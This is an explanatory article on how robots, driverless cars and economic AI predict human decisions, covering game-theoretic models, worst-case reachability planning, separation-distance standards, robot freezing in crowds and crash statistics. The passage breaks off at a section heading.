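# Predicting human decisions so that robots and economic AI can act safely among people

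## Why a robot among people needs to know what they will do

Human behaviour prediction is the branch of robotics and artificial intelligence that forecasts what people will do, so that a machine working near them can act sensibly. For example, a delivery robot in a hospital has to decide whether to cross a corridor ahead of a nurse, and a driverless car has to judge whether the driver behind will let it merge. The field takes its methods mostly from control theory and its models of people from psychology and economics.

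Driverless cars now make such decisions routinely. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reports that Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, had extended its service to 14 cities by September 2026. In California alone, its cars completed 1,528,823 driverless rides that month, about 51,000 a day, according to state regulator data cited in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026).

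Economic AI, which here means software that sets prices, bids in auctions, bargains or plays games with people, also has to predict what people will do. A pricing program has to predict what buyers will pay, much as a self-driving car has to predict whether a human driver will brake, although a wrong prediction about a buyer usually costs only money.

### How a robot plans

To plan its way across an empty corridor, a robot needs four things. The first is a description of the present situation, called the state, which includes its own position and speed and where the walls are. The second is a set of actions to choose from, such as steering and accelerating. The third is a reward function, a rule that scores what happens, with points for reaching the far side, a small penalty for every second spent and a very large one for hitting something. The fourth is a model that predicts, from the current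 state and the chosen action, where the robot will be a tenth of a second later.

The robot then plans by searching over possible sequences of actions. It uses the model to predict the total reward each sequence would earn over a fixed number of steps, and picks the one with the highest total. Often it carries out only the first action, then observes again and replans, because the model is never exactly right. In an empty corridor, the model only has to predict physics. A ball rolling across the floor adds little difficulty, because its motion is also a matter of physics.

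A person is now walking down the corridor towards the line along which the robot will cross. They are 8 m from the line, moving at 1.4 m/s, and could run at 3 m/s. The robot needs 4 seconds to cross and counts as in the way throughout. Door A is on the side wall before the line and door B is beyond it, so the person has to cross the robot's path only if they are going to door B.

If the person walks, they reach the line after 5.7 seconds, 1.7 seconds after the robot has cleared it. If they run, they get there in 2.7 seconds, while the robot is still in the way. So whether it is safe for the robot to go depends on what the person is about to do, which no sensor measures. Worse, the person can see the robot and may slow down for it or hurry to get ahead of it.

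### Two players, two rewards

The roboticist Anca Dragan (2017), in *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action*, writes this situation down as a game for two players. The state now has three parts, x = (x_W, x_R, x_H), for the world, the robot and the human. At each step the robot takes an action u_R and the person an action u_H, and each has a reward function:

r_R(x, u_R, u_H; θ_R) for the robot

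r_H(x, u_R, u_H; θ_H) for the person

Both actions appear in both functions. The robot earns less if the person walks into its path, and the person loses time if a robot is standing in front of door B. The symbols after the semicolons are parameters, numbers that fix what each player wants. In the corridor, θ_H would cover which door the person is heading for and how much the person minds a delay. The robot cannot look θ_H up, and the person does not know θ_R either. (Dragan doubts that even the robot has its own θ_R right, since designers are bad at writing down what they want.)

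A person's internal state is whatever drives their actions but cannot be observed directly, including their wants, attention, beliefs and driving style. In an interview with Craig, Chari and colleagues (2017), *Dynamical Systems*, Dragan gives the example of watching someone cook. An onlooker can tell whether the cook is bored, angry or unsure of the recipe without being told.

Each player's total reward, R_R for the robot and R_H for the person, is the sum of their rewards over steps 0 to T. The robot tries to maximize R_R, which depends on both players' actions, but it controls only its own. The person's best actions also depend on the robot's. The standard solution is the Nash equilibrium, a pair of plans in which neither player could do better by changing only their own plan. If people played equilibria, the robot could compute one and use the person's plan in it to predict what they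 will do.

The same two lines of notation also describe a shop if u_R is a price, u_H is the decision to buy or walk away, and θ_H is the most that the buyer would pay. Economists have long used the smallest games of this kind, with two players and two moves each, to study how firms set prices.

### Why not simply solve the game

Dragan gives three reasons for not modelling the person as someone who solves this game, and they have not aged equally well.

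*The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2013) proves that planning for two or more agents, each with only a partial view of the situation, is NEXP-complete. The computation is therefore intractable, since no algorithm can solve every such problem in time that grows only as a polynomial of the problem's size. This is true even when the agents share a single goal, so the difficulty does not depend on a conflict of interest.

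A worst-case theorem doesn't rule out useful approximations, though, and these have improved. Intractability is now a weaker objection for games with three players than it was in 2017. Fridovich-Keil, Ratner and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Iterative Linear-Quadratic Approximations for Nonlinear Multi-Player General-Sum Differential Games*, start from a guess at everyone's strategy and simulate what would follow. They then approximate the real game around that simulated path with a simpler one, with linear motion and quadratic costs, that can be solved directly. They move the strategies a small step towards that solution and repeat. An ordinary laptop took less than a quarter of a second to solve the game for a simulated intersection with two cars and a pedestrian. A small wheeled robot crossing a room with two people in it could re-solve its game in under 50 milliseconds, fast enough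 to replan as it moved. The method isn't guaranteed to converge, and any answer it reaches is an equilibrium of the simplified game, which may not be an equilibrium of the real one.

A game may also have many equilibria. The corridor has at least two: the robot goes and the person waits, or the person goes and the robot waits. Each is stable because stopping is the best reply once the other party is going. Even by solving the game perfectly, the robot could not determine which equilibrium the person has in mind. Dragan links this problem to players who want different things, but it can also arise between players who want much the same thing. Peters, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2020), in *Inference-Based Strategy Alignment for General-Sum Differential Games*, give the example of people who meet while walking and must pass on one side or the other. Either side works if both choose compatibly,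 but if they act on different equilibria, the outcome may be very bad for everyone.

Fridovich-Keil and colleagues found the same thing experimentally. They had three simulated people swap places in a narrow hallway and started their algorithm from 500 random guesses. Nearly all the runs settled into one of three patterns, which differed in who made room for whom. In the other five, the simulated people came within half a metre of one another, although they were meant to stay a metre apart.

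A robot can narrow down the possible equilibria by watching the person. In *A Bayesian Framework for Nash Equilibrium Inference in Human-Robot Parallel Play* (Bansal, Xu and colleagues, 2020), a robot arm picked and placed objects close to a simulated person who might be defensive, selfish or inclined to follow social norms. When the robot inferred the equilibrium from the person's behaviour, it had less than half as many collisions as with the best alternative method. But this approach works only by adding evidence about the particular person to the game theory, so the robot still has to predict people.

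Dragan's last reason is that people do not decide this way, which faster computers would not change. Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2024) ran the largest test so far, in *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning*. They collected 93,460 choices from 4,673 people in 2,416 different two-by-two games and measured how well various theories predicted them. They scored the theories on a scale from 0%, the accuracy of random guessing, to 100%, the accuracy of a neural network trained on the same kind of data. Nash equilibrium scored 24%, while a model in which players dislike risk, assume that their opponent moves at random, and often but not always pick the better option scored 82%.

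The players were strangers who read numbers off a table and played each game once, with no feedback and at most 50 cents of bonus at stake. Pedestrians have had years of practice at passing each other in corridors, so the 24% should not be applied to them. Still, the result makes equilibrium a poor default for a first encounter.

### Disturbance, obstacle or decision-maker

If the robot doesn't solve the full game, it needs a cruder model of the person. The crudest treats the person as a disturbance, the control engineer's word for an outside push on a system, such as wind. Leung, Schmerling and colleagues (2020), in *On Infusing Reachability-Based Safety Assurance within Planning Frameworks for Human-Robot Vehicle Interactions*, built a safety controller of this kind for a full-scale automated car. In the usual equation, the state x changes as f(x, u, d), where u is the robot's controls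 and d is the disturbance. The researchers used d for the other driver's steering and braking and assumed the worst case. A situation counts as unsafe if the other driver could do something that would cause a collision however the robot responded. This test uses no psychology, so in the corridor the two doors don't matter, and the robot considers only the person's distance of 8 m and top speed of 3 m/s.

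A robot that treats a person as a moving obstacle forecasts where the person will go, holds that forecast fixed and plans around it. In the corridor, it would assume the person keeps walking at 1.4 m/s, calculate a time of 5.7 seconds, and set off. In an essay, *The future of AI needs to have more people in it*, Dragan complains that autonomous cars lump pedestrians and other drivers together with rolling balls and plastic bags blowing down the street. The forecast may be excellent, and may even include probabilities for several paths, but it cannot change with the robot's own plan. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues point out that the car therefore misses plans that would work because others would react, and that it may drive into danger by trusting a forecast that the pedestrian will get out of the way.

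In practice, designers of such cars leaned towards caution. Dragan told Craig and colleagues in 2017 that cars which treated drivers as obstacles were physically safe but not very effective. Those cars would not merge without a large gap, and they could sit at an intersection indefinitely because people kept coming, an example of what roboticists call the freezing robot problem. A fleet that completes 51,000 rides a day in one state evidently gets through intersections, but the ride count is not evidence of how its software models other drivers.

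A robot that treats the person as a decision-maker assumes that they choose u_H in pursuit of r_H and in view of what the robot is doing. It then predicts what the person would do if it pulled out now and what they would do if it waited. Someone heading for door B who sees the robot start across will probably slow down, but someone looking at a phone will not. This more realistic forecast takes longer to compute. In the simulated driving scenes of *Dynamically Switching Human Prediction Models for Efficient Planning* (2021), planning around a human who responds optimally to the robot took roughly four times as long as planning around the simplest fixed forecast. The robot also has to estimate what the person wants, for instance from which way they drift as they approach the doors, and that estimate can be wrong.

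Dragan argues that robots need this last kind of model. They already have a theory of physics, either as equations or learned from data, and among people they will also need a theory of mind, an account of what people will think, want and do. The core of the argument is hard to dispute. Since u_H appears in the robot's own reward, the robot cannot rank its actions without assuming something about the person, and even "keeps walking at the same speed" is a minimal assumption about a mind. The evidence that a richer assumption helps is more modest. Dragan cites a driving-simulator study by her own group in which cars that modelled drivers' reactions earned significantly more reward than cars that treated the driver as an obstacle. However, the study measured this gain with the robot's own reward function, and a simulator study is poorly suited to detecting rare crashes.

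Leung and colleagues worry about rare crashes. They use a probabilistic model of the human driver, but they list three problems with relying on it alone. It does not strictly rule out any collision, it may miss dangerous but unlikely actions, and it takes too long to consult when a driver suddenly does something wild. Their car therefore combines both treatments. A planner predicts what the other driver will do and picks a route, while a separate controller, running a hundred times a second, changes that route only as much as it must to keep an escape open whatever the other car does. In the corridor, the planner would send the robot across ahead of a walking person, but the controller would hold it back because the person could run.

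## Planning for the worst a person could do

Worst-case planning means choosing actions that stay safe whatever the person does, within stated limits on how fast they can move. The safety controller in Leung and colleagues' car is one example.

### Everywhere a person could be

The basic tool is the reachable set, which contains all the positions a person could occupy by a given time, under stated limits on speed and acceleration. If someone can move in any direction at up to 3 m/s, their reachable set after one second is a disc of radius 3 m. After four seconds it is a disc of radius 12 m, minus any areas that walls block off. A robot that stays outside the set throughout its manoeuvre cannot collide with the person, whichever way they go.

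In the corridor, the robot needs 4 seconds to cross. Someone running at 3 m/s covers 3 × 4 = 12 m in that time, so the robot may cross only if nobody is within 12 m of its path. The person is 8 m away, so it waits. If the robot could assume the person would keep walking at 1.4 m/s, it would need only 1.4 × 4 = 5.6 m of clearance and could go at once. Assuming a limit on acceleration reduces the clearance much less. Someone walking at 1.4 m/s who can gain 2 m/s every second reaches 3 m/s in 0.8 seconds and still covers 11.4 m in the 4 seconds.

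A disc is easy to draw, but a cyclist can't turn on the spot, and where a car could be in four seconds depends on its present speed and heading. Engineers compute such shapes with a method called Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, which Bansal, Bajcsy and colleagues (2019), in *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Framework for Predicting and Analyzing Human Motion*, set out for a pedestrian. The method looks for a function V(τ, z) that is zero or negative wherever the person could be after τ seconds, and positive everywhere else. It starts from a function l(z) that is zero or negative only where the person is now, and then solves

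∂V/∂τ + max over u_H of [∇V · f(z, u_H)] = 0, with V(0, z) = l(z)

Here z is a position, f(z, u_H) is the person's velocity if they take action u_H, and ∇V is the gradient of V, which points outwards at the edge of the set. The maximizing action is the one that moves the edge outwards fastest. For the runner, the solution is V = (distance from the starting point) − 3τ. At τ = 4, V is zero 12 m from the starting point, which gives the same disc as before.

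### The pursuit game

Staying outside a reachable set treats the robot's plan as fixed, but a robot that sees someone start to run can respond. The fuller version of worst-case planning is therefore a game. The robot tries to make its smallest future distance from the person as large as possible, and an imaginary, hostile person tries to make it as small as possible. If d(x) is the distance between them in state x, the value of the game over the next T seconds is

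V(x) = max over u_R, min over u_H, of [the smallest d(x(t)) for t from 0 to T]

If V(x) is larger than the space their two bodies take up, the robot can respond safely to anything the person could do. The robot should avoid getting into situations where V(x) is smaller than that.

A computer finds V by working backwards. With no time left, the value is just the present distance. With k short steps left, it is

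V_k(x) = min { d(x), max over u_R of min over u_H of V_(k−1)(x′) }

where x′ is the state that the two actions lead to. The robot picks an action, the person picks the reply that is worst for the robot, and the result can't be better than the distance right now. If the steps are made infinitely short, this rule becomes a differential equation, the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation. Chess programs search in much the same way, although a chess opponent really is trying to win.

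The 12 m rule applies to a robot that must finish crossing once it has started, but a robot that can turn back needs less room. If it can reverse instantly, it is never more than 2 seconds from the nearer side, so even at the halfway point it needs the person to be only 6 m away. Someone walking will have covered 2.8 m by then. The robot can therefore cross ahead of a walker who starts 8.8 m away and still be safe if they break into a run at any moment. If the walker starts 8 m away, the robot would have to turn back after 1.8 seconds.

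Planning for the worst case is difficult because it takes so much computation. On a grid with 100 points in each dimension, the positions of one robot and one person on a floor have 100 million possible combinations. Adding a speed and a heading for each raises the number to 10 million billion.

### The case for assuming the worst

The best argument for planning this way is how much driving it would take to show statistically that a car is safe. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) estimate that human drivers have about one fatal accident per million hours. They suppose that society will want machines to be a thousand times safer, with one fatal accident per billion hours. A car that has an accident once every N hours on average has at least a 13% chance of driving N hours without one, so N accident-free hours aren't enough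 to distinguish it from a car that never has accidents. A billion hours is about 30 billion miles, and in principle the test would have to start again after every change to the planning software.

Simulation doesn't solve this problem, they argue. Suppose engineers have shown that a simulator correctly predicts the accident rate of one driving program. A new program may, once in a hundred million times, do something odd that confuses human drivers. The earlier check doesn't show that the simulator reproduces their confusion.

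Since 2017, this argument has weakened for comparisons with human drivers, but it still holds against the thousandfold target. Waymo gave 1.53 million driverless rides in California in September 2026. Even if each ride had lasted a full hour, the billion hours needed for the thousandfold target would take 54 years at that rate, while the few million needed for a comparison with human drivers would take a few months.

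A worst-case rule doesn't require a record of how often people do things. It covers the child chasing a ball and the teenager who jumps in front of the robot to see what happens, however rare they are in the data. An inspector can also check it by measuring the robot's speed and braking distance, without having to analyze a neural network.

Predictions can also fail in ordinary situations. In an example from Bansal and colleagues, a robot predicted that a person would walk to one of two goals, but the person walked straight ahead between them. The robot planned with probabilities, gave the middle too little weight, and hit the person. The full reachable set would have included the middle. But the researchers say that planning around the full set makes robots much less efficient and can leave them unable to move in a crowd.

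### Robot arms

Factories have for years used a worst-case rule called speed and separation monitoring, which requires a robot arm to stop before a person can reach it. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification from 2016, gave formulas for the distance needed. According to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026), those formulas are now in a binding annex of ISO 10218-2:2025, the main safety standard for robot installations.

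The protective separation distance S_p is the closest that a person may be to a moving, dangerous part of the robot. *Safe physical HRI* (2019) gives it as a sum:

S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

S_h is how far the person moves before the robot has stopped, S_r is how far the robot moves before it reacts, and S_s is how far it moves while braking. C allows for the part of a body that can enter the sensor's field before the sensor detects it, and the two Z terms allow for errors in measuring where the person and the robot are. For a robot that brakes at a steady rate a, *Safety-aware time-optimal motion planning with uncertain human state estimation* (2022) writes this out as

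S_p = v_h (T_r + v/a) + v T_r + v²/(2a) + C

where v_h is the person's speed towards the robot, v is the robot's speed towards the person, T_r is the robot's reaction time, and C now covers all the sensing errors.

Suppose an arm moves at 1 m/s, reacts in 0.1 seconds, brakes at 5 m/s² and needs a 0.1 m allowance for sensing errors. It takes 0.3 seconds to react and stop. In that time, a person walking at the standard speed of 1.6 m/s covers 0.48 m and the arm covers 0.2 m. Adding the allowance gives a minimum separation of 0.78 m. The formula also gives the fastest speed allowed at a given distance. With the person 0.5 m away, this arm may move at about 0.5 m/s, and at 0.26 m it must be standing still.

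In a typical installation, a laser scanner monitors two zones around the robot. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes how the robot runs at normal speed while the outer zone is clear, slows steadily as someone comes through it, and stops when they enter the inner one. Better sensing allows much smaller distances. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) reports that an arm can keep working with someone about 0.2 m away if the system continuously measures the person's whole pose and computes reachable sets for both person and arm. This is good evidence that worst-case planning need not be clumsy. If an arm can stop in a fraction of a second, it has to account only for what a person could do in that time, so the reachable set is small.

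A robot cannot keep a separation distance in some tasks, such as helping a disabled person dress. In *Provably Safe and Efficient Motion Planning with Uncertain Human Dynamics*, Li, Figueroa and colleagues (2021) let their robot touch the person as long as any impact would be too weak to hurt. They point out that a robot that had to rule out all contact might freeze, because the arm it is dressing could be anywhere nearby.

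### Cars

Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors, who worked at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance technology, proposed a set of rules for automated cars called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. The simplest rule sets a minimum following distance. It supposes that the car in front brakes as hard as it can, that the car behind is still accelerating during its response time ρ, and that the car behind then brakes only moderately. The gap must be large enough that they don't touch even then:

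d_min = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + a ρ)²/(2 b_min) − v_f²/(2 b_max), or zero if this is negative

The speeds of the rear and front cars are v_r and v_f. The rear car accelerates by at most a and then brakes by at least b_min, and the front car brakes by at most b_max.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b_min = 4 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s². The rear car covers 10.25 m before it starts to brake, reaching 21 m/s, and needs another 55.1 m to stop. The front car stops in 25 m. The minimum gap is therefore 40.4 m, or about two seconds of driving at 20 m/s.

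When the gap falls below d_min, the rear car must brake as in the formula, at b_min or harder once the response time is over. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that always does this never hits the car in front, provided the front car brakes no harder than b_max and doesn't reverse. They extend the rules to lane changes and junctions. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) gives formally verified versions of the rules for cars driving in the same direction or towards each other.

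The guarantee is deliberately limited to not causing an accident, and doesn't extend to never being in one. A car surrounded by others in the middle lane of a busy motorway can do nothing to stop one of them from swerving into it. The Mobileye researchers write that forbidding such situations "amounts to staying in the parking lot". The limit follows the duty of care in negligence law, under which people must take reasonable care and allow for reasonable mistakes by others.

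### Which worst case?

*Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles* (2020) says that this approach removes the need to estimate what road users intend. The formula does leave out the plans of the individual driver ahead, but setting b_max still requires an assumption about how hard drivers and cars in general brake. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that if the front car brakes harder than b_max, their proof fails and there may be a crash. If b_max is set to infinity, the rear car has to treat every car ahead as though it were already standing still. In the example, the gap then grows from 40 m to 65 m, and the researchers say that normal traffic could not flow. They want regulators to choose the numbers.

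The rule for oncoming cars assumes even more. It defines a distance as safe if both cars can stop within it when both start to brake after their response time. The rule doesn't cover a driver who has fallen asleep and never brakes, although this is physically possible.

The factory rule has a similar limit. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) gives the speeds that a related standard, ISO 13855, sets for placing light curtains, the beams that stop a machine when someone breaks them: 1.6 m/s for a walking body and 2 m/s for a reaching hand. People can run faster than that. If the worker in the earlier example ran at 3 m/s, the arm would need 1.2 m to stop in time instead of 0.78 m. Using the standard's speeds in effect means assuming that people don't run at robots, which is reasonable in a factory with trained staff but might not be in a school.

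IEEE 2846, a 2022 standard for automated driving, sets out which aspects of other road users' behaviour a safety model has to make assumptions about, such as how hard they might brake or accelerate. The assumptions should cover what is "reasonably foreseeable", but the standard does not specify their numerical values.

Even the 3 m/s limit in the corridor example is a judgement about how people behave. A sprinter can run at over 10 m/s, which would require 40 m of clear corridor and close most hospital corridors to robots. At the factory's 1.6 m/s, 6.4 m would be enough and the robot could go. Worst-case planning and prediction therefore both rely on claims about what people do, and part of the dispute between them is over which behaviour is unlikely enough to leave out. Worst-case planning still differs in that it treats everything within its limits as equally important and makes those limits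 explicit, so that others can dispute them.

### An opponent kept close to the prediction

In *Safe Interactions via Monte Carlo Linear-Quadratic Games*, Christie and Losey (2025) argue that robots should plan for the worst case. Because people are inherently unpredictable, they want a robot's behaviour to hold up against unexpected decisions instead of relying on the robot's ability to anticipate them. They model the interaction as a zero-sum game, in which whatever the person gains the robot loses. The robot picks a sequence of actions u to minimize a cost J, which increases with slow progress and closeness to the person, while the person picks a sequence w to maximize J.

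It matters who has to commit first. The game has two values:

upper value = min over u of max over w of J(x, u, w)

lower value = max over w of min over u of J(x, u, w)

Suppose a robot and a person meet head-on. Each can go left or right, and the penalty is 1 if they collide and 0 if they don't. If the person chooses first, the robot takes the other side and the penalty is 0, which is the lower value. If the robot chooses first, a hostile person steps in its way and the penalty is 1, which is the upper value. A real robot can't see the person's choice in advance, so Christie and Losey have it plan for the upper value.

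Solving this game exactly is usually infeasible, so their method approximates the solution. It first solves a simplified version of the game, much as Fridovich-Keil and colleagues do, to get a rough plan for each side. It then improves both plans by making small random changes. An inner loop changes the person's actions and keeps the changes that raise the robot's cost, plus an occasional one that lowers it, so that the search doesn't get stuck. An outer loop changes the robot's actions in the same way, but favors changes that lower the robot's cost.

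The designer also sets a safety margin, λ. The robot has an ordinary prediction ŵ of what the person will do, and the search considers only sequences w for which ‖ŵ − w‖² ≤ λ. When λ is near zero, the robot plans only for actions close to its prediction, and when λ is very large, it plans for any action. Christie and Losey added this limit because a robot that allowed for any action at any time would do little except back away. Their method therefore still needs a model of people, but the model doesn't have to be very accurate.

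They tested it in three simulated settings: two points moving on a plane, two cars, and two robot arms sharing a workspace, with one arm playing the person. Averaged over 100 runs, it was the fastest of the methods they compared, and its costs were closest to those of the exact solution where they could compute one. The exact solution took more than an hour to compute for the cars, and they could not compute one for the arms, whose state has 26 dimensions. In another simulation, with up to ten people, a larger λ produced fewer collisions and longer routes.

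A further 1,089 simulated trials tested the effect of wrong predictions. The simulated people ignored the robot, avoided it or followed it, and the robot's model assumed one of these three behaviors. Collisions were generally rarest when the model was right, so the quality of the prediction still affected safety at the margin used in these trials (λ = 1).

In the experiment with real people, 24 participants walked around a room collecting Lego bricks for a tower while a small drone flew circuits. Each participant spent five minutes with the new method and five with the method of Fridovich-Keil and colleagues. With the new method, the drone came within half a metre of participants significantly less often, which the researchers counted as a collision. It also completed slightly more circuits, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.14). Participants rated the drone as safer and more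 attentive when it used the new method.

This is decent evidence that the new method solves the worst-case game better than an older approximation. We learn little from it about whether worst-case planning beats prediction, because neither drone planned for what the person would probably do. The method also doesn't provide the kind of guarantee that the reachable set gives, since a random search that stops after a fixed number of tries may miss the worst thing a person could do.

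### Assuming the worst only when it matters

Another compromise keeps the worst case but limits when it applies. A robot that treats pedestrians as hostile for the whole of its route will slow down early and steer far around them, although most of what they do in the first few seconds can't hurt anyone. Lo, Fernandez and colleagues, in *Towards Safe Motion Planning in Human Workspaces*, therefore assume the worst only at critical states, where a wrong move can do damage that the robot can't undo. When two paths cross, that is the last step before a possible collision. The robot chooses its actions to maximize

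E[r_0 + r_1 + … + r_(T−1)] + min over u_H of Q(x_T, u_R, u_H)

The first part is the reward expected along the way, using an ordinary prediction of what the pedestrian will do. The second is the value Q of the final step T if the pedestrian then does the worst they can. In practice, the planner discards any plan that leads to a step where a collision is possible.

The researchers first put a robot in a public atrium and watched how people reacted. Some cooperated with it, some kept well away and some pushed past in front. They then simulated all three types, while their planner assumed that everyone was cooperative. In 20 simulated crossings with a robot and three pedestrians, the results were:

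| Planner | Average delay | Trials in which the robot planned from the start to slow down |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case throughout | 4.95 s | 100% |
| Prediction, with an emergency check | 3.35 s | 30% |
| Worst case at critical states only | 3.22 s | 85% |

None of the three collided with anyone. Prediction without the emergency check would have led to collisions in 70% of the trials.

Assuming the worst case only in critical states cut the delay by 35% compared with assuming it throughout. The new planner also saved time over the predictive planner with an emergency check, but the difference was too small to mean much in 20 trials. The clearer benefit was smoothness. All three planners had to slow down in every trial, but the slowdown was unexpected in 70% of trials with the predictive planner and in only 15% with the new one.

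The zero collisions depend on generous definitions. A collision meant coming within 0.8 m of someone while moving faster than 0.3 m/s, so a slow bump didn't count. The worst case was also fairly mild, since Lo and colleagues let pedestrians depart from their normal speed by only about 0.7 m/s. Under the same limit, the person in the corridor could reach 2.1 m/s and the robot would need 8.4 m of clear space, still slightly more than it has. In an earlier version of the work, *Robust Motion Planning and Safety Benchmarking in Human Workspaces*, Lo, Alkoby and Stone leave out people who deliberately block the robot. They add that their guarantee depends on a correct model of what people can do, which only trials among real people could confirm.

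## What excessive caution costs

In the corridor, a robot that allows for a runner usually loses only a few seconds. Elsewhere, the same caution can have much worse effects. The robot may never get across, other road users may run into it, it may block everyone else's way, and people may learn to take advantage of it. There is good evidence that cautious robots get stuck, but the argument that people will exploit them is still mostly theoretical.

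### Getting stuck

Suppose people walk down the corridor in single file, 10 m apart, at 1.4 m/s, all heading for door B. The next person is never more than 10 m from the robot's path, so the robot never crosses if its planner requires 12 m of clearance because someone might run. A planner that predicts that people will keep walking requires only 5.6 m, so the robot can cross in every gap if it sets off within about 3 seconds of each person passing.

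Real people don't space themselves so evenly. If they arrive at random, a long gap turns up sooner or later and even the cautious robot gets through. For an average spacing s, a walking speed v and a required clearance d, the average wait is

wait = (s/v) × (e^(d/s) − 1 − d/s)

The exponential makes the wait grow very quickly as the corridor fills up:

| Average spacing | Average wait, 12 m needed | Average wait, 5.6 m needed |
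|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 8 s | 1.4 s |
| 4 m | 46 s | 4.7 s |
| 2 m | 9.4 min | 18 s |

Roboticists call the extreme case the freezing robot problem. *Unfreezing the Robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) describes how, once a robot's surroundings in a crowd are complex enough, its planner classifies every way forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes needless evasive moves. *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) points out that a workable path usually exists, so the planner is usually wrong to rule out every path.

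The trouble arises partly because forecasts get vaguer the further ahead they go. Suppose a planner keeps 0.5 m away from where it expects each person to be in one second, 1 m away from where it expects them in two seconds, and so on. Two people walking side by side, 4 m apart, leave plenty of room between them now. But for four seconds ahead, the planner puts a forbidden disc of radius 2 m around each of them, and the two discs touch, closing the gap. With a dozen people, the discs can cover the whole floor. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2018) calls this the uncertainty explosion.

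Trautman and Krause argue that the planner is too cautious because it ignores how people make room for one another. Forecasting each person more accurately, as many researchers tried to do, doesn't fix this. In the corridor example, if the walkers are 5 m apart, each will keep to 1.4 m/s as long as the robot waits. A robot that forecasts this perfectly never crosses, because it needs a gap of 5.6 m. Yet if it set off with the next person 5 m away, that person would only have to slow by about a tenth, to 1.25 m/s, to let it through.

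*Real Time Crowd Navigation From First Principles of Probability Theory*, by Trautman and Patel, illustrates the alternative with a robot facing people who are too close together for it to pass. The robot sets off anyway because its model predicts that they will move apart, and it gets through. Trautman found that, in a university cafeteria, a planner with such a model behaved unsafely much less often than one without it.

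A robot can avoid some freezing without relying on people to cooperate. *Frozone* (Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues, 2020) defines a robot as frozen when the people in front of it are all within Ω, the distance it must keep from everyone, and each is less than 2Ω from the next. With Ω = 0.5 m, the robot cannot pass between people standing 0.9 m apart. The method identifies pedestrians heading across the robot's path, predicts where they will be shortly, draws a boundary around those positions and steers the robot clear of the whole area. This cut the rate of freezing by more than 80% compared with earlier methods. *Frozone* is designed for crowds of up to about one person per square metre. In denser crowds, according to the paper, freezing is hard to avoid unless people cooperate.

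Trautman and Krause's argument about dense crowds is convincing, but their claim that individual forecasts and their uncertainty have "little to do with" freezing is too strong in general. Replacing the 12 m rule with a forecast was enough to get the robot moving when people were 10 m apart, although no forecast of them as individuals would have helped when they were 5 m apart.

### Being hit from behind

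A car that hesitates can endanger the driver behind, who expects it to go. Sunberg, Ho and Kochenderfer (2017), in *The Value of Inferring the Internal State of Traffic Participants*, warned that automated cars were usually too conservative, which could be dangerous. They cited a study in which such cars drove 1.2 million miles without being legally responsible for any accident, but still had more accidents per mile than ordinary cars.

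That comparison was unfair to the automated cars. *Comparison of Automated Vehicle Struck-from-Behind Crash Rates with National Rates* (Goodall, 2021) discusses what appears to be the same study, which was based on only 11 crashes. The study counted every collision involving an automated car, even those that did no damage, but for human drivers it used estimates of crashes serious enough to report to the police.

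Companies testing automated cars in California had to report every crash. Goodall used matching definitions to compare their reports from October 2014 to March 2020 with data from a study that had put cameras and sensors in the cars of more than 3,500 ordinary drivers. Other vehicles rear-ended the automated cars 17.2 times per million miles, compared with 3.6 times for the ordinary drivers' cars.

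Some of this gap reflects where the cars were driving. Waymo tested mostly along suburban commercial roads, and its rate of 10.4 was not clearly different from the human drivers' rate of 7.6 in business and industrial districts. Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, tested mostly in downtown San Francisco and had a rate of 43.6, but there were no good figures for human drivers in areas that dense.

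The remaining difference was mostly in crashes where the car in front had stopped. Moving automated cars were rear-ended about as often as moving human-driven cars in similar districts, but stopped automated cars were rear-ended 8.9 times per million miles, compared with 1.8 for human drivers in business districts. Goodall concludes that if the automated cars' behaviour contributed, the problem was more likely when and where they stopped than how hard they braked. Hesitation would produce this pattern, but so would strict obedience to the law, such as coming to a complete stop before turning right on a red light. Most of the crashes happened at low speed and did little damage.

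The latest data no longer show driverless cars being hit from behind more often than human-driven cars. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, covers about 50 million miles that Waymo's cars drove without a human driver from 2021 to 2024. Other vehicles hit them from behind 0.26 times per million miles, 40% less often than they hit human-driven cars in the same areas. With only 13 such crashes, the 95% confidence interval runs from 65% less often to 3% more often, so there may be no real difference, but a large excess is very unlikely.

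These two studies do not show a fall from 17.2 to 0.26, because Teoh and colleagues counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. That criterion excluded 78% of the incidents in their sample, so their figures would not show an increase in very minor bumps.

The figures are also consistent with the possibility that caution may cause a small number of crashes in which Waymo's cars are hit from behind. Waymo's cars crashed 68% less often than human drivers overall, and ran into the back of other vehicles 91% less often. They were also hit from behind less often, but by a much smaller margin, so these crashes made up 20% of Waymo's total, compared with 11% for human drivers. But a careful car among ordinary drivers would show this pattern even if it never hesitated, because it has less control over other drivers' mistakes than over its own driving.

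Hard braking can also hurt people inside the car. The OECD's *Waymo Robotaxis Cause Injuries and Disrupt Emergency Services in U.S. Cities* (2026), an AI-written summary in the organisation's incident database, mentions sudden braking that injured Waymo's test drivers and safety operators. Some of that braking may have been necessary.

### Blocked streets

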